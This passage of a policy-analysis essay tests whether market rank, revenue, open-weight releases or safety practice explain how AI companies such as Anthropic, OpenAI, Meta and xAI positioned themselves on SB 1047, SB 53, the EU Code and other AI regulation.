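But OpenAI moved in the same direction as it fell behind. It endorsed the Illinois audit law in May, asked California to strengthen SB 53 in August and called for mandatory federal rules in September. If market rank drove the two companies' positions, those positions should have diverged. A shared cause is more likely, such as the jump in capabilities that Lehane cited when he explained OpenAI's change of mind, or growing public concern about AI. In October, while it still led in revenue, Anthropic circulated a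 federal draft softer than its June framework.

Meta's record doesn't support the prediction either. Meta opposed SB 1047 in 2024, and Joel Kaplan said in February 2025 that the company would not sign the draft Code as it stood. Both came before Llama 4 disappointed customers in April and Meta refused the Code in July. xAI went from a tie for second place on Chatbot Arena to first place in Artificial Analysis's ranking, but its support for regulation narrowed over the same period. Musk had backed all of SB 1047, while xAI signed only one chapter of the Code.

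Revenue may be a better measure than rank if a company's position depends on whether it can afford to comply. OpenAI's annualized revenue grew from about $3.5 billion in August 2024 to about $50 billion in autumn 2026, even though it lost first place. Higher revenue makes audits easier to accept, so OpenAI's change in position is consistent with its growing wealth. But Meta has been rich throughout, and its position has not changed in the same way.

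Companies might also act on the market position they expect to have. Anthropic could have supported regulation in 2024 because it thought it would soon be the leader. It underestimated how fast it would grow. Epoch AI cites reports that Anthropic expected its revenue to grow at most fourfold in 2026, which would have taken its run rate from $9 billion to $36 billion by December. The run rate had passed $80 billion by the end of October. Still, Epoch AI interprets Anthropic's and OpenAI's internal forecasts as implying that Anthropic would overtake OpenAI during 2026 or 2027. Those forecasts do not show what Anthropic expected when it wrote its 2024 letters, so this explanation remains possible.

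The prediction fails for actual rank. A weaker claim, that growing companies come to tolerate regulation, fits OpenAI but not Meta.

### Do large companies of every rank seek softer rules?

This prediction, from the weakening version of the capture account, has the most support. Anthropic was a small challenger in 2024 when it asked for fifteen changes to SB 1047, several of which would have reduced its own costs or risks. In 2026, as the market leader, it drafted a federal bill that let evaluators certify themselves. OpenAI asked California to accept an agreement with a federal agency in place of state duties, and backed a liability shield in Illinois. Google and Meta opposed SB 1047 and objected to drafts of the Code.

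Anthropic's draft is especially useful for comparing the two versions because a leading company was proposing the rules itself. If the barrier version were right, Anthropic should have written requirements that were expensive for rivals. Instead, the draft's evaluators need no license and set their own standards, which is cheap for everyone. The draft would also have removed state laws that imposed costs on all the large developers. Hashim thought it read as though Anthropic had put its business interests ahead of its safety concerns. He also quoted Nat Purser of AVERI, who argued that a federal law that displaces state safety laws should at least be able to change over time.

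Anthropic's wariness of the government may also have shaped the draft, though it does not explain the missing standards for evaluators. Ten days after the draft leaked, Anthropic published a prospectus warning investors that its views on AI safety could bring investigations or selective enforcement. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* that the company thought it might also face trouble over government contracts and staff visas.

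The same prospectus contains weak evidence against the barrier version. Anthropic told investors that it had advocated rules that could "slow our growth relative to competitors" (quoted in Lansing, 2026, *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*), which would be an odd thing to write if it expected regulation to hurt its rivals more. The evidence is weak because the statement comes from a section that lists what might go wrong, where companies have a legal reason to mention every danger and no reason to describe the advantages they hope for.

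Several actions do not fit the prediction that these companies will try to weaken rules. Musk asked for no changes to SB 1047. Anthropic supported the Massachusetts evaluations while its largest rivals opposed them. OpenAI endorsed audits in Illinois and asked for a stricter SB 53. The prediction describes what these companies usually do when a rule is still open to negotiation, but it has too many exceptions to be reliable in any particular case.

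It also does not establish capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense. Anthropic intended to change SB 1047, and the legislature granted many of its requests, but a critic would also have to show that the changes harmed the public. A critic could argue this about the limits on enforcement before harm, but would find it much harder to argue about the removal of the rule on uniform prices. OpenAI's 2025 proposal would have removed most of the company's duties in California, but the legislature granted very little of it.

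### Why OpenAI accepted in Europe what it resisted in California

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but later signed the EU Code, which describes safety work in more detail. Its market position changed little between the two decisions, since it led in revenue from AI models both times, but its options were different. Opposing SB 1047 might have spared OpenAI the whole law, because Newsom could still veto it. The AI Act was already law, so refusing to sign the Code would only have meant proving compliance another way.

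Google also opposed SB 1047 and signed the Code. OpenAI followed a similar pattern with SB 53. It sought an exemption while the legislature was debating the bill, welcomed the law after Newsom signed it, and later listed it among the laws it had backed. A company that behaves this way is trying to reduce its duties while it can, and then making the best of those that remain. This supports the weakening version without assuming anything about rivals.

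Meta is the exception. It could not escape the Act by rejecting the Code, and it accepted extra work to avoid signing.

### Open weights and copyright

Meta's practice of releasing open weights explains its record better than its market rank does. Meta opposed SB 1047, which would have made it partly responsible for altered copies of its models. It also refused to sign the Code, whose safety chapter contains duties that fit open-weight models badly. But it called SB 53, which placed no such burden on open weights, a positive step. If Meta had objected to regulation because it was behind its competitors, it should have objected to SB 53 too, since it was no closer to the leaders in September 2025.

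The comparison is flawed because SB 53 also required less work than SB 1047 or the Code, and Meta may simply have preferred a lighter law. Meta also stayed outside the Code while it was not releasing the weights of its leading models, and Zuckerberg's objection to delay would apply equally to closed and open models. Open weights probably explain much of what Meta did in 2024, but less of what it wants now.

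Open weights explain almost nothing about xAI's positions, because the company has released the weights of older models and still supported the two sets of rules that dealt most directly with safety. Concerns about copyright and disclosure are a much better explanation for its refusal to sign the rest of the Code, given its stated objection and its later lawsuit in California. Copyright is a weak explanation for Meta's refusal, because Meta rejected the other chapters too.

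### Safety practice, incidents and lawsuits

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter AI rules, assesses companies' safety practices in its AI Safety Index. The institute collects public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire, and a panel of outside experts uses them to assign letter grades. The July 2025 edition used 33 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, and xAI and Meta a D each.

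The institute published these grades the day before Meta refused the Code. The three companies with the best grades signed every chapter, and the two with the worst did not. This supports the idea that companies accept rules close to what they already do. However, the index does not measure lobbying, and the institute favors regulation, so it may have graded companies that share its outlook more generously.

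The grades also don't match the companies' positions on SB 1047. In the December 2024 edition, three months after the veto, xAI received a D− and OpenAI a D+, although Musk had supported the bill and OpenAI had opposed it.

Anthropic already had a framework like those SB 53 and the Code call for, which explains why it endorsed the bill and signed the Code. This does not explain why it tolerated the parts of SB 1047 it disliked, or why it supported evaluators who could publicly disagree with its conclusions. Sincere concern about catastrophic risk would explain both, as well as why Anthropic remained more favorable to regulation than OpenAI, Google and Meta while its revenue grew about two-hundredfold. But such concern does not explain why the provisions on evaluators in its federal draft are weak.

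The break-in at Hugging Face explains the timing and wording of OpenAI's August 2026 request, which dealt with that kind of incident. It cannot explain why OpenAI endorsed audits in Illinois two months before the break-in. Lehane's explanation, that relatively strong rules could help win back the public, fits both actions. A wish to reassure stock market investors is a less convincing explanation, because Altman ruled out a 2026 listing within a week of OpenAI's call for federal rules.

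Fear of lawsuits could explain OpenAI's support for the Illinois liability shield. It fits poorly with the company's later support for audits and incident reports, which create records that people could use against OpenAI in court.

### Limits of the test

Five companies are too few for a statistical test. If one of the four companies in Menlo's survey had been picked at random to refuse the Code in July 2025, it would have been the one with the smallest share of business use a quarter of the time. The match with the safety grades is only a little more impressive. If the two companies that held back had been picked at random from the five, they would have been the two with the lowest grades one time in ten.

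Comparing the companies' positions on more dates adds less evidence than it seems to, because the positions are not independent. The same people ran Anthropic when it wrote its letters on SB 1047 and when it endorsed SB 53, and SB 53 included many of their earlier requests. The companies also watched one another. Meta announced that it would not sign the EU Code after OpenAI and Mistral had said they would, and xAI announced its decision after all the others.

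Some results depend on how one classifies a position. Lansing writes that Anthropic publicly opposed SB 1047, linking to a report on its July 2024 letter. On that reading, Anthropic opposed a strict rule as a small company and endorsed a lighter one as it grew, which is roughly what the barrier version predicts. Anthropic's August letter is a better guide to its final view because it addresses the amended bill, but Anthropic never asked Newsom to sign that bill.

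The public record also leaves out most lobbying. Wei and colleagues cited press reports that companies support regulation less in private than in public, and Anthropic's federal draft became known only because someone leaked it. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI may have unleaked drafts too. If so, the record makes Anthropic look more inconsistent than companies whose proposals stayed private.

Motives are even harder to establish, because different motives can lead to the same act. Anthropic would have endorsed SB 53 if it feared catastrophe, if it wanted to stop rivals from cutting back on safety work, or if it wanted credit for supporting a law that placed almost no burden on it. Internal emails and board papers, which sometimes come out in lawsuits, could show which of these motives it had.
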